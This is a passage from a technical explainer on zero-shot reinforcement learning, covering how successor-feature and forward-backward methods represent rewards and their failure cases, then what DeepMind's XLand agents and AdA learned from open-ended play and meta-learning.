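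The goal "exactly one of purple or cube" pays (1 − pc)/2, which is 1 when p and c have opposite signs and 0 when they match. Suppose the agent has the features 1, p and c, and the data contain all four objects equally often. The features are then uncorrelated, so the best weight for each is the average of the reward times that feature:

- The constant gets (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = ½.
- Colour gets (0 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.
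- Shape gets (0 − 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.

| Object | p | c | Reward for "exactly one" | Best fit | Reward for "purple or cube" | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple cube | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Purple sphere | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Yellow cube | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Yellow sphere | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best fit is ½ for every object, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. It represents both properties and can pursue either one alone, but it fails on this new combination of them. Adding a fourth feature, pc, fixes the failure, because the weights (½, 0, 0, −½) then reproduce the reward exactly.

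An agent can still succeed when a reward is outside the span. The reward for "purple or cube" is also outside it, but the best fit still ranks every right answer above the wrong one. Of the 16 possible selections of objects, six give rewards inside the span. For eight of the other ten, the object with the highest fitted reward is a right answer. For the remaining two, "exactly one" and its opposite, "both or neither", every object gets the same fitted reward. The Boolean task algebra could handle all 16 because it kept a separate value for each object, which is equivalent to having four features.

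The fit also depends on how often each object appears in the data. If 70% of the objects are purple cubes and the other three kinds make up 10% each, the best fit for "exactly one" is about 0.09 for the purple cube, 0.36 for each of the two right answers and 0.64 for the yellow sphere. Least squares fits the common object much more closely than the rare ones, so the agent now heads for the yellow sphere, which is a wrong answer.

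Adding products of features works in a small room, but covering every combination of k yes-or-no properties requires 2ᵏ features, which is 1,024 for ten properties and more than a million for twenty. Multiplying colour and shape features also can't add new information, such as which cube is heavier.

### Can forward-backward methods represent any reward?

Di Ventura and colleagues write that forward-backward representations "can in theory represent any reward function", because they assume no list of features in advance. Bendib and colleagues limit the guarantee to reward functions in the span, for both methods. The two statements are compatible, because the first assumes an exact factorisation of M. In a world with n states, a table of visits that includes the starting state has rank n, so F and B need at least n dimensions to reproduce it exactly. Every reward function then lies in the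 span. With fewer dimensions, the task vector loses information. For example, if B contains only 1, p and c, the average of B(s′)r(s′) is (½, 0, 0) both for "exactly one" and for a reward of ½ everywhere.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured the trade-off in a grid of four rooms with 104 positions, small enough to calculate every error exactly. With successor features, replacing the reward with its closest fit caused an error that disappeared once there were enough features. Forward-backward representations avoided this error but had one from imperfect factorisation, which shrank as the dimension grew. The error in learning the representation grew with the dimension for both forward-backward representations and universal successor features. The total errors were similar in size, and Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that the methods merely trade one source of error for another.

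A robot's joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values, so an exact factorisation generally isn't possible. Practical agents use far fewer dimensions than one would need, such as 50 or 512. Even 512 features would cover every combination of only nine yes-or-no properties, and the learned features may not match the combinations a user cares about.

### Keeping the features different

One simple way to learn φ is to train a network to predict the features of the next state from the current features and the action. However, a network can make perfect predictions by giving every state the same features, which are then useless. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found that the usual safeguards prevent this total collapse, but the features of different states still become more alike during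 training. This narrows the range of rewards the features can express well.

Their method, RLDP, penalizes the distance between the average of φφᵀ and the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, as 1, p and c are in the balanced room. Even a small weight on this penalty kept the features from becoming more alike.

Jajoo and colleagues compared the methods on 16 tasks for simulated bodies, giving each method 512 features. The maximum score was 1,000. RLDP had a higher average score than forward-backward representations on nine tasks and a lower one on seven. It scored 733 against 567 at making a four-legged robot jump, but only 493 against 977 at making a two-legged walker flip. An untrained network's features scored only 191 and 132 on these two tasks. RLDP did best where the data covered few kinds of behaviour, beating all the other methods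 on five of six such tasks. Its prediction target involves only recorded actions, whereas the other methods must also estimate the results of actions that may not be in the data.

More features can also make the policy harder to train. Most methods practise on task vectors pointing in random directions, and Bendib and colleagues show that in high dimensions these directions mostly have little to do with what the agent can do. For a random task vector of length 1, the expected variance in reward between policies is

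(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d,

where the λs measure how much the feature totals of different policies vary in each direction. If their sum stays fixed, going from 50 to 500 dimensions cuts the variance to a tenth. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same reward, and noise hides the difference. Bendib and colleagues instead build task vectors from the discounted feature totals of recorded stretches of behaviour, which improved zero-shot performance by an average of 20%. They note that benchmark tasks tend to call for plausible behaviours that the data are likely to contain. The gain is therefore weaker evidence about goals that call for behaviour unlike anything in the recordings.

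### Finding a better task vector

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, change how the task vector is computed without changing the trained agent. They prove that the reward an agent loses by pursuing a fitted reward is at most the largest error in the fit times the difference between the agent's long-run visits and the best policy's. A poor fit therefore loses no reward if the agent's visits still match the best policy's, as they do for "purple or cube".

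Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector and splits the sampled states into high-reward and low-reward groups. It then adjusts the vector to widen the gap in fitted reward between the two groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. The adjustment takes about a second. Tu and colleagues tested BLS on OGBench, a set of simulated maze and object-handling tasks. The average success rate rose from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward representations, and from 32.6% to 45.3% with a newer method called TD-JEPA. The gains were smaller when the agents saw only images. In that setting, the success rate with forward-backward representations rose from 37.5% to 39.1%.

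In one maze, Tu and colleagues varied the number of features. Least squares succeeded in 74.3% of attempts with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500, while BLS succeeded in 87.7% and 79.6%. Both methods used the same trained agent for each number of features, and BLS's success with 500 features shows that this agent had policies that could solve the maze. Most of the drop with least squares must therefore have come from the choice of task vector.

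The same thing can happen in the four-object room. The agent with features 1, p and c already has a policy that achieves "exactly one". The task vector for "purple but not a cube" sends it to the purple sphere, which is a right answer for "exactly one". Least squares does not find this vector because its fit gives every object the same value. BLS would not find it either, because its measure of the gap between right and wrong answers is best when colour and shape both have weight zero.

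In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) search for a task vector whose policy would earn more of the actual reward. For each candidate, they use F and B to estimate how much more often its policy would visit each recorded situation than the recorded behaviour did, then weight the recorded rewards by these ratios. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, this method, ZOL, averaged 40.2% on OGBench, about the same as least squares. It raised success from 7.6% to 33.5% on a task with several objects, but lowered it from 69.9% to 51.9% in one maze.

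ZOL also has a limitation in the four-object room, because its estimated visit ratios are weighted sums of the same three features and the reward for "exactly one" is uncorrelated with colour and shape. Every candidate therefore gets the same estimated reward, apart from a side effect of the step that keeps the ratios positive. A practice attempt would provide the missing information, because picking up the purple sphere once would bring the reward. But practice is not always enough to improve the task vector. Tu and colleagues gave two other methods 20 practice episodes per task, and the methods averaged 20.8% and 27.7% across five kinds of features, compared with 28.7% for least squares and 35.1% for BLS without practice.

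### Poor or incomplete data

Even with suitable features, an agent can misjudge actions that its data don't cover. Jeen found that forward-backward agents predicted higher values as their datasets got smaller and less varied, even though they earned little reward. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward action from the records of a maze with two goals. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach both. The ordinary agent overvalued the missing actions and reached neither goal, while a version with a penalty on the values of unrecorded actions reached both. On a wider set of tasks with 100,000 recorded steps per dataset, two versions with this kind of penalty scored 137% and 150% as much as the original.

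Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined the estimates of M directly. Many were far too large, and a considerable number were negative, which is impossible for a measure of how often an agent visits a state. Enlarging the networks didn't help, so the team redesigned them and restricted value estimation to actions close to the recorded ones. Their policy also generates several plausible actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With 100,000 recorded steps, their method, BREEZE, beat the original in 11 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset. In one combination, the walker's score rose from 264 to 525. A robot arm's score for reaching targets rose from 7 to 36, well below the 84 it reached with the full dataset. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they may overstate what a user would get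 without a way to pick that point.

Partial observations cause two errors. When Jeen added noise to the states that B receives, the agent misidentified the task. When the noise affected F and the policy, the agent misidentified its own situation. Jeen's remedy is to add memory, so that the networks can use a history of observations and actions. Memory can also let an agent make new distinctions, such as telling heavy cubes from light ones when the difference shows only in how they move.

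### Goals that are not sums of rewards

All of these methods assume that success is a total of rewards for individual states, but some goals don't have this form. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the goal is to take both actions equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always takes it, and if the rewards are equal, every mixture is equally good. No reward function makes the even mixture the only best policy, so these methods can't be given this goal.

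Under an ordinary reward r, a policy's score is Σ M(s) r(s), where M(s) is its long-run visits to state s. Bagatella and colleagues allow the score to be any differentiable function of M, which covers goals such as exploring widely, matching another agent's pattern of visits or staying within limits. They train the agent with a bonus for randomness, so that it learns stochastic policies as well as deterministic ones. The length of the task vector controls how random the policy is, from entirely random at length 0 to nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1. At test time, the agent estimates the visits that each of 1,024 task vectors would produce and picks the vector that best meets the goal. This search goes beyond the single step that Di Ventura and colleagues allow in strict zero-shot learning.

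In a simple simulated world, the new method, Soft FB, averaged 0.89 over seven kinds of goal, and the ordinary method averaged 0.68. Both used a separate generative model to estimate visits. They tied at 0.99 on ordinary rewards. For pure exploration, Soft FB scored 0.90 and the ordinary method 0.37. On a task with constraints, Soft FB scored 0.65 and the ordinary method 0, although Soft FB's results varied greatly between runs. Bagatella and colleagues prove that the learned policies include a near-optimal one for every differentiable function of M, but the full guarantee requires task vectors with infinitely many dimensions.

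Even then, some goals cannot be expressed as a function of M, such as visiting each object an odd number of times. Suppose one agent always visits the purple cube once, while another tosses a coin to decide whether to visit it twice or not at all. If early and late visits count equally, both agents average one visit, so no function of M can distinguish them, even though only the first ever makes an odd number of visits.

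## What did DeepMind's XLand agents learn from playing many games?

In 2021 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, rewarded agents for pursuing as many goals as it could generate, instead of training them on recordings without a goal. The agents played games in XLand, a simulated 3D world of platforms, ramps and movable objects. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues then tested them on games they had never played (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). The work is old for this field but still useful because the goals come from a fixed, published list, so readers can work out in what sense each test was new to the agent.

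### A language for goals

Objects in XLand come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). Two or three players share each world and can pick objects up. Each player also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds.

All goals are built from four relations:

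- near(a, b): a and b are at most one metre apart.
- on(a, b): a touches the top of floor b.
- hold(a, b): player a is holding object b.
- see(a, b): b is in player a's field of view or, between two objects, nothing blocks the line from one to the other.

Filling in the objects, the players and the coloured floors gives 212 basic statements, such as near(purple sphere, opponent). A goal in the tests has up to three options, joined by "or". Each option joins up to three statements, or their negations, by "and". An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and at each step the agent earns

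r(s) = max over options of (min over the statements in that option),

where a statement counts as 1 if it is true in state s and 0 if it is false. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one gets min(1, 0) = 0 for the first option. If the opponent is in view, the second option gives 1, so the reward for that step is 1.

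Well-known games turn out to be short in this language:

| Game | One player's goal | The other player's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek | see(me, opponent) | not see(opponent, me) |
| Capture the flag | on(purple cube, blue floor) and on(black cube, blue floor) | on(purple cube, grey floor) and on(black cube, grey floor) |

The language has no way to refer to purple things in general. In the room with two cubes and two spheres, "fetch exactly one of purple or cube" becomes "hold(me, purple sphere) or hold(me, yellow cube)", which lists the objects that qualify.

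Some goals can't be expressed in the agent's goal language. None of the 212 statements mentions slabs, so nobody can ask the agent to fetch one, although it can see slabs and pick them up. The reward also depends only on the current state, so the language can't express "touch the cube and then the sphere". Shah (2021), in *Building agents that know how to experiment*, predicted that the agents would fail at any goal their language can't express, and gave the example "move all the pyramids near each other". The language can express that example in the test worlds, which contain exactly one pyramid of each colour, by using three "near" statements, one for each pair. But those statements would no longer be enough if someone added a second yellow pyramid, because the language has no word for "all".

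### How new were the held-out games?

Stooke and colleagues estimate that three options of three statements each allow more than 10¹⁸ different goals and 10³⁷ different two-player games. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each final agent played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents could therefore have practised only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

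The team also rejected any training game equivalent to a held-out one, even if the two matched only after a swap of colours. An agent therefore could not pass a test by playing a familiar game with yellow in place of purple.

However, the filter compared whole games, each made up of one goal per player. Hide and seek never came up in training, but Stooke and colleagues note that agents sometimes had the goal of seeing the other player when that player had a goal other than hiding. For the seeker, then, only an opponent with the goal of hiding was new. When goals were longer, the agent's own goal was probably new too, but only as a new combination of relations from the same list.

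The tests also don't show which concepts the agents combined. The network receives each statement as five labels: the relation, and a colour and a shape for each of the two things it relates. It could therefore learn "purple" once and apply it to cubes, spheres and pyramids. But the goal language names only nine objects, so an agent with a separate detector for each could do equally well. To distinguish these agents, a test would need to keep the purple sphere out of every training goal while allowing other purple objects and other spheres. Stooke and colleagues held out games and worlds, but not objects or relations.

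### Choosing what to practise

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training, because the agent either always succeeds or never earns any reward. The training program therefore tested each candidate task in ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player acting at random. It kept the task if the random player did badly and the agent reliably beat it without yet scoring highly. With one possible choice of thresholds, the program would reject a task if the agent scored above 450 in any of its ten episodes.

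Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds. From time to time, the program replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and altered the copy's thresholds slightly. The later training games had stronger opponents, more conflict between the players' goals and fewer options to choose from, although nobody had programmed it to make the games harder in any particular way.

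The team repeated the process for five generations. For its first 4 billion steps, each new generation imitated the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, an agent that satisfied its goal earned its next reward by undoing it, then by satisfying it again, and so on. This encouraged agents to change things in their world, whereas under the ordinary reward, an agent that has reached its goal risks losing reward if it touches anything.

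Stooke and colleagues removed parts of this process to test which mattered. An early agent trained with the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without the task selection and the unusual reward, agents learned nothing useful. They tested the later stages using the score that an agent matched or beat in 90% of tasks. Removing the copying between agents lowered this score by about 20%, and also replacing the network's goal-attention module lowered it by about another 30%. Removing the task selection alone lowered it by about 65%. Task selection therefore appears to have mattered more than the design of the network.

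### Which concepts did the designers teach?

The agent's network has a memory that receives camera images and signals from the agent's body, but not the goal. The *relation predictor* takes the state of the memory and the labels for one statement, and estimates whether the statement is currently true. The goal-attention module then uses the goal and these predictions to select the relevant parts of the memory, which the rest of the network uses to choose an action.

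The module does this for the whole goal and for each option separately, estimating the future reward each time. If one option looks better than the current plan for the whole goal, the agent acts as if that option were its only goal. The design relies on the fact that an optimal agent can earn at least as much from "A or B" as from A alone, because it can always ignore B.

In one recorded episode, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first it could see the floor but not the sphere, and its estimate for the whole goal stayed close to its estimate for the floor option. When the sphere came into view about two and a half seconds in, the estimate for the sphere option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

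The relation predictor learned from labelled answers rather than from reward. During training, the simulator supplied the true answer for every relation in the agent's goal, and a standard classification loss pushed the predictions towards these answers. The same loss also shaped the memory that the predictor reads. Because the memory does not receive the goal, it had to hold the information needed to predict any relation that a goal might contain. The designers therefore taught the agent what "near", "on", "see" and "hold" mean for the nine objects, much as they would train an image classifier with labelled photographs.

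XLand is therefore poor evidence that an agent can acquire such concepts from reward alone. Agents without the goal-attention module still learned to play, which suggests that the labels were not essential. But that comparison replaced the module's whole architecture, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels. It is better to look for concepts learned from reward among things that had no labels, such as ramps, dead ends and the habits of other players.

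### Performance on the held-out games

The main test had 1,678 pairings of a world and a game. The agent played each one with seven sets of co-players, which made 11,746 tasks. Games differ greatly in how much reward is available, so Stooke and colleagues divided each score by what the best mixture of reference agents could earn. The final agent scored at least 82% of that benchmark in 90% of the tasks, and its median was 112%.

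The agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. Nearly all of the others required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which Stooke and colleagues judged impossible even for a human player. In one other task, a rare simulator fault had put the object out of reach. The agent thus earned some reward in every task that a human could solve, though this required only one rewarded step out of 900.

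The agents also got better at held-out games while practising others. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the final agent during its training and had them play hide and seek against each other in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although none had trained on the game.

The agent sometimes scored well without following the logic of its goal. In XLand's version of rock-paper-scissors, a player can earn reward by holding any of three coloured spheres, unless the opponent holds the same colour or the colour that beats it. In one test the opponent always went for the yellow sphere, so the simple solution was to pick up the purple one, which beats yellow. An earlier agent picked a sphere more or less at random, while the final agent took the yellow sphere from the opponent and tried to keep it.

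Another test required the black and yellow cubes each to be near the purple cube, but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them several times. After about 50 seconds it found a correct arrangement by chance and left the cubes alone. It never observes its reward, so it must have judged from the images that it had succeeded. A commenter in an online discussion of DeepMind's announcement objects that recognising success is much easier than planning for it, since the simulator can check for success with a few lines of code. The relation predictor made recognition easier still, because it had learned to estimate exactly the three relations in this goal.

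### Changing the goal partway through

During training, an agent kept the same goal for a whole episode. Stooke and colleagues tested whether it could cope with a change of goal mid-episode, using 500 tasks whose goals each had only one statement. The agent pursued one goal for a minute and then had two minutes for a different one. It scored almost exactly as well on the second goal as an agent whose memory the team had wiped at the switch.

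This is good evidence that the goal input controls the agent's behaviour, since the old goal left no habit that interfered with the next one. The result is weaker evidence about how the agent handles unfamiliar goals, because only 212 statements and their negations exist, and the agent had very probably pursued most of them in its 700,000 games.

The agent that kept its memory had already spent a minute in the same world, so it could have remembered where the objects for the second goal were. If it did, this gave it no visible advantage over an agent that had to look around again. It may have stored little about objects unrelated to its first goal, or finding an object may take such a small part of two minutes that any advantage was hidden.

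### Ramps, chasms and followers

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, and the final agent earned no reward in six of them. Those six had simple goals, and the difficulty came from the worlds or the other players.

One agent improvised a ramp. Its goal was to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, in a world without ramps. The training worlds never had a floor that was inaccessible in this way. The agent circled the platform and threw objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent froze it there with its gadget. The agent's estimate of future reward rose quickly once it faced the frozen slab with the pyramid beyond, and it walked up. Ordinary ramps were common in training, so the agent may have applied a concept it already had to an unusual object.

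It is less clear how reliably the agent could do this. The forum post *Did they or didn't they learn tool use* (2021) points out that the videos show agents climbing to higher floors, but the results list zero reward for Tool Use Climb 1, a task with the same description. This is probably because the task needed more than one ramp. Stooke and colleagues report that agents could sometimes build one ramp but failed when they had to build several in a row. DeepMind writes that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently. An agent that freezes a slab after a lucky throw would succeed fairly often when it needs one ramp, but rarely when it needs several.

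In other tasks, the agent had to build a bridge across a chasm to reach an object. It earned some reward when the gap was narrow, but it fell into wider gaps and could not get out. No training world contained a place the agent could not escape. To learn to avoid such places, an agent must distinguish them from ordinary drops, and nothing in training had made that distinction useful.

In the follower tasks, the agent had to get another player onto a particular floor. The other player's goal was to stay near the agent, so the agent only had to walk to that floor, but it never did. An agent can't see another player's goal, so it would have had to move around and notice that the other player followed. Stooke and colleagues report that it didn't experiment with its co-player in this way, although it readily experimented with cubes.

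The chasm and the follower both seem to require a new distinction, even though the goals are ordinary and the interface can express them. This fits Shah's rule of thumb that a trained network copes with new values of a feature only if that feature varied widely in training. XLand's colours, shapes and goals varied a great deal in training, but the chance of getting trapped was always zero. Shah expects the agents to fail in any world that doesn't look very much like XLand. The improvised ramp is a partial exception, since every floor in training was accessible, but Shah presents the rule only as a first approximation.

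The world's physics did not vary either, as the commenter on DeepMind's announcement also notes. The agents never had to discover how an unfamiliar object behaves. DeepMind added that requirement in XLand 2.0, the later version in which it trained AdA.

### Fine-tuning on the hard tasks

Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the final agent on a selection of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes. DeepMind reports that the original training took 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many. For comparison, Stooke and colleagues also trained a new agent from scratch on each task for 100 million steps.

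| Agent | Average score, as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Original agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Original agent, fine-tuned | 77% |

Even a perfect agent would score below the maximum of 900 because it needs time to reach the objects, so all three agents did somewhat better relative to the best achievable score than relative to 900. The selected tasks were also harder than average, since the original agent scored 585 out of 900 (65%) across the whole hand-written set.

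The easier follower task was among them. The agent had earned no reward there before fine-tuning, but afterwards it consistently led the other player to the right floor. It may have learned in those 30 minutes to recognise a player that follows it, or only that walking to the floor earns reward in this task. Stooke and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned agent with a co-player that behaves differently, which would help distinguish these explanations.

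In most of the tasks, the agent trained from scratch never earned any reward, so the original training clearly gave the pretrained agent a large advantage. But the agent trained from scratch also had to learn to walk, grip objects and interpret images, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of concepts from the benefit of these basic skills. A fairer comparison would have used an agent that had practised moving and gripping in the same worlds but had pursued only a few goals.

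### What the agent's activity revealed

Stooke and colleagues recorded the agent's internal activity at 180,000 moments in test tasks to find out what the agent represented. They looked separately at the memory, the part that processes the goal, and the output of the goal-attention module.

For each part, the researchers used a *Kohonen network*, a method that sorts recordings into groups. It has 900 units arranged on a disc. Each recording goes to the unit it resembles most, and training moves that unit and its neighbours a little closer to the recording, so similar moments end up near each other on the disc. They gave the method no information about what was happening in the game. After training, they calculated how often a property, such as "the agent is holding something", was true among each unit's moments. If that share was above a cut-off, they guessed "true" for all of the unit's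 moments.

They measured the guesses by *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of true cases guessed correctly and the share of false cases guessed correctly. Suppose a property is true 10% of the time. Someone who always guesses "false" is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Stooke and colleagues counted a property as represented if the guesses about it had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8.

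By this standard, the memory contained information about whether the agent was holding an object and whether the episode was in its first half. Both were missing from the part that processes the goal but reappeared in the output of the goal-attention module. The number of options in the goal, by contrast, was clear in the part that processes the goal and absent from the module's output, perhaps because the agent no longer needs it after choosing an option.

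The agent also represented whether it was in a rewarding state, which it had to work out without observing the reward. The labels again explain part of the result, because the formula for the reward needs only the truth values that the relation predictor had learned to estimate. The network still had to apply the right formula to each goal, including combinations it had not met in training. Nobody changed the network's activity to see whether the agent would behave differently, so the evidence comes only from reading that activity. The agent does seem to use the information, because in the cube puzzle it stopped rearranging the cubes when it had succeeded.

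### Relations that the analysis could not find

Stooke and colleagues also tested whether the activity represented relations in options that the agent was not pursuing at the time, but could not find this in any of the three parts. They conclude that the agent has a good but focused understanding of its world and attends mainly to what matters for its current option.

This would be important if it held for concepts in general, because an agent that represents a distinction only while its current goal depends on it would be poorly prepared for the next goal. Training on reward gives some reason to expect this pattern. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* (2021), who had worked on simpler agents of this kind, writes that they have less incentive to understand whatever seems irrelevant to the goal.

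The negative result does not establish this much, because the team tested whether *every* prediction about the relations in the goal was correct at that moment, not whether any particular relation held. Suppose a goal contains four relations and the predictor gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four predictions are then right in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of moments. To pass the test, the network's activity would have to differ between these moments and the other 19%. A good predictor could therefore fail, because if the activity clearly marked the moments when a prediction was wrong, training could have used that signal to correct the errors.

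The matching positive result was easier to get. Stooke and colleagues found that the activity did show when the agent was in a rewarding state and had also predicted the relations of its active option correctly. If those predictions are usually right in rewarding states, this property is nearly the same as being in a rewarding state, which the analysis had already found that the activity showed. The two results may differ largely because of how the researchers defined the properties.

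The method could also miss information that is there. A Kohonen network groups moments by their overall similarity, so it mainly captures whatever changes the activity most. A relation that affects only a few of the 256 numbers in the memory might barely affect the grouping, even if a linear probe could read it perfectly. A property that fails to reach 0.8 therefore does not dominate the activity, but it may still be present.

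A linear probe could also fail because the agent lacks information, even if it has the concept. For example, an agent carrying a pyramid towards the orange floor can't tell whether two objects behind it are near each other, but it may still have the concept *near*. In the episode with the yellow sphere, the agent favoured the other option while the sphere was out of sight. Its estimate for the sphere option rose as soon as it saw the sphere, so it already had the concepts that option required.

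A more direct test would check whether agents represent properties that no goal had made relevant. Slabs would suit this test because they come in the same three colours as the other objects but never appear in a goal. An agent with a general concept of purple should distinguish a purple slab from a yellow one, while an agent with nine separate object detectors need not. Stooke and colleagues did not test for the colour or shape of any object.

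## Can an agent learn a new concept within a few minutes of play?

The original XLand agents always played under the same physics. DeepMind later trained AdA (short for Adaptive Agent) in worlds with hidden rules. AdA gets several attempts at each task and often works out what to do within minutes. But it may only be learning facts about objects it could already tell apart, which is much easier than learning to make a new distinction.

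### How training teaches an agent to experiment

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. In the memory-based version, an *episode* consists of several *trials* of the same task. After each trial, the world returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. When the episode ends, the training program wipes the memory and picks another task.

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, describe a task that shows why remembering pays. The world contains three spheres, and holding one of them creates the object that the agent needs. A trial lasts ten seconds, which is only enough time to reach one sphere. An agent with memory can repeat a success and avoid a failure, so its chances improve from trial to trial:

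| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| Remembers earlier trials | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The right choice differs from task to task, so no fixed response does better than guessing. The training objective includes the reward from every trial in an episode, so it favours weights that make the network store what happened and use it later. Training takes billions of steps, but during a test the weights stay fixed and only the contents of the memory change.

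In the ideal case, the agent behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule:

P(rule | experience) ∝ P(experience | rule) × P(rule),

where P(rule) is how often the rule came up in training. At first each sphere has a probability of 1/3. If the agent tries one and nothing happens, that sphere's probability falls to 0 and the other two rise to 1/2.

### Hidden rules in XLand 2.0

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, which adds *production rules* to the original XLand. Each rule has a condition, such as near(yellow sphere, black cube), and a list of products. When the condition comes true, the objects in it vanish and the products appear. A task can hide whole rules from the agent, or only an object or a relation within them. In a typical training task, the agent must trigger a chain of one to four rules to get the objects in its goal. The task also includes distractor objects and dead-end rules, which can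 use up objects the agent needs.

In the test task "Wrong pair disappears", the agent's goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. The agent's input shows that two rules exist but not what they do. One rule makes a black cube when the agent brings the right objects together. The other destroys objects the agent needs, which makes success impossible in that trial. The world also has ledges that the agent can drop from but not climb back up.

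In its first trial or two, AdA tries different combinations and finds either the cube or the dead end. After a dead end, the reset brings the objects back, and AdA still has a record of what happened. Once it has found the solution, it collects the right objects by a more efficient route, which raises its score because it earns reward for every moment it holds the cube. By the eighth trial, it does almost as well as a version that DeepMind fine-tuned on the test tasks.

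AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each step, AdA combines the camera image, the goal, any visible rules, the last action and the last reward into a list of numbers. It can therefore use its reward as evidence, whereas the original XLand agents never observed theirs. The transformer compares the current list with stored ones and draws most on those it scores as relevant. The memory covers about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. Agents with a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single state of fixed size, failed to adapt.

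AdA's curriculum also differs from the original one. The training program keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA predicted its future reward least accurately, and trains AdA only on those. The program measures these errors in the last trial, because large errors in earlier trials may just mean that AdA is still experimenting. Agents trained with this curriculum did far better than agents trained on random tasks.

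### How well AdA adapts

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks that combined familiar objects and relations in new ways. None had the same goal and rules as a training task, and the world layouts were also new. AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, with the biggest gain from the first trial to the second. It was still improving at 8 and 13 trials, although its training episodes never had more than six. Eight trials take at most 5 minutes and 20 seconds.

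AdA did not seem to give up early reward to learn more. Its first-trial scores were almost the same in eight-trial episodes as in one-trial episodes. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this may be the best policy in XLand 2.0, or that their training may have discouraged giving up early reward.

The researchers also had 100 people play 30 hand-written tasks, after practising on 23 others. Both the people and AdA improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the people's. This compares only how fast they adapt to a new task. AdA had already practised in XLand for 100 billion steps. Its training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, including a week to train a smaller network that AdA imitated at first.

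Among transformers with 6 million to 265 million weights, larger ones scored higher after the same number of training steps, especially when they had many trials. For a fixed amount of computation, a transformer with 57 million weights did best. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks led to better results than training on a pool of 200 million, and the larger of the two networks tested gained more from the bigger pool. Task variety also mattered. When every training task took place in the same empty room, transformers with more than 42 million weights did worse than smaller ones.

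### Learning a name from one example

In "Wrong pair disappears", AdA can already tell the objects apart and only has to find out what they do. Learning an unfamiliar word for a visible object is similar. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) reports that an agent learning words by changing its weights needed thousands of episodes before it showed any sign of knowing one, largely because it was also learning to see and move.

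Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, trained an agent to learn a word from a single introduction. The agent explores a room with three objects and, when it looks at one, receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". The environment then moves everything around and gives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". It assigns the made-up names at random in each episode, so the agent can't store their meanings in its weights.

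The best agents picked up the right object 98% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One of them had a memory that stored each image under the words the agent received at that moment. When told to pick up a dax, the agent looked up "dax" and retrieved its views of that object. A transformer did equally well, while a plain recurrent network averaged 61%. All of these agents were also trained to reconstruct what they had seen and read. Without that training, agents with every type of memory scored about the same as guessing.

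This tests whether the agent can learn a new name, because the word is the only new information. If the agent's visual network produced the same output for two objects, looking up "dax" would not help it choose between them. The results with unfamiliar objects support this reading. An agent trained with 20 objects was almost perfect with ten it had never seen, but an agent trained with only three did much worse. The names were equally new to both agents, so the difference is probably in what their visual networks had learned to tell apart.

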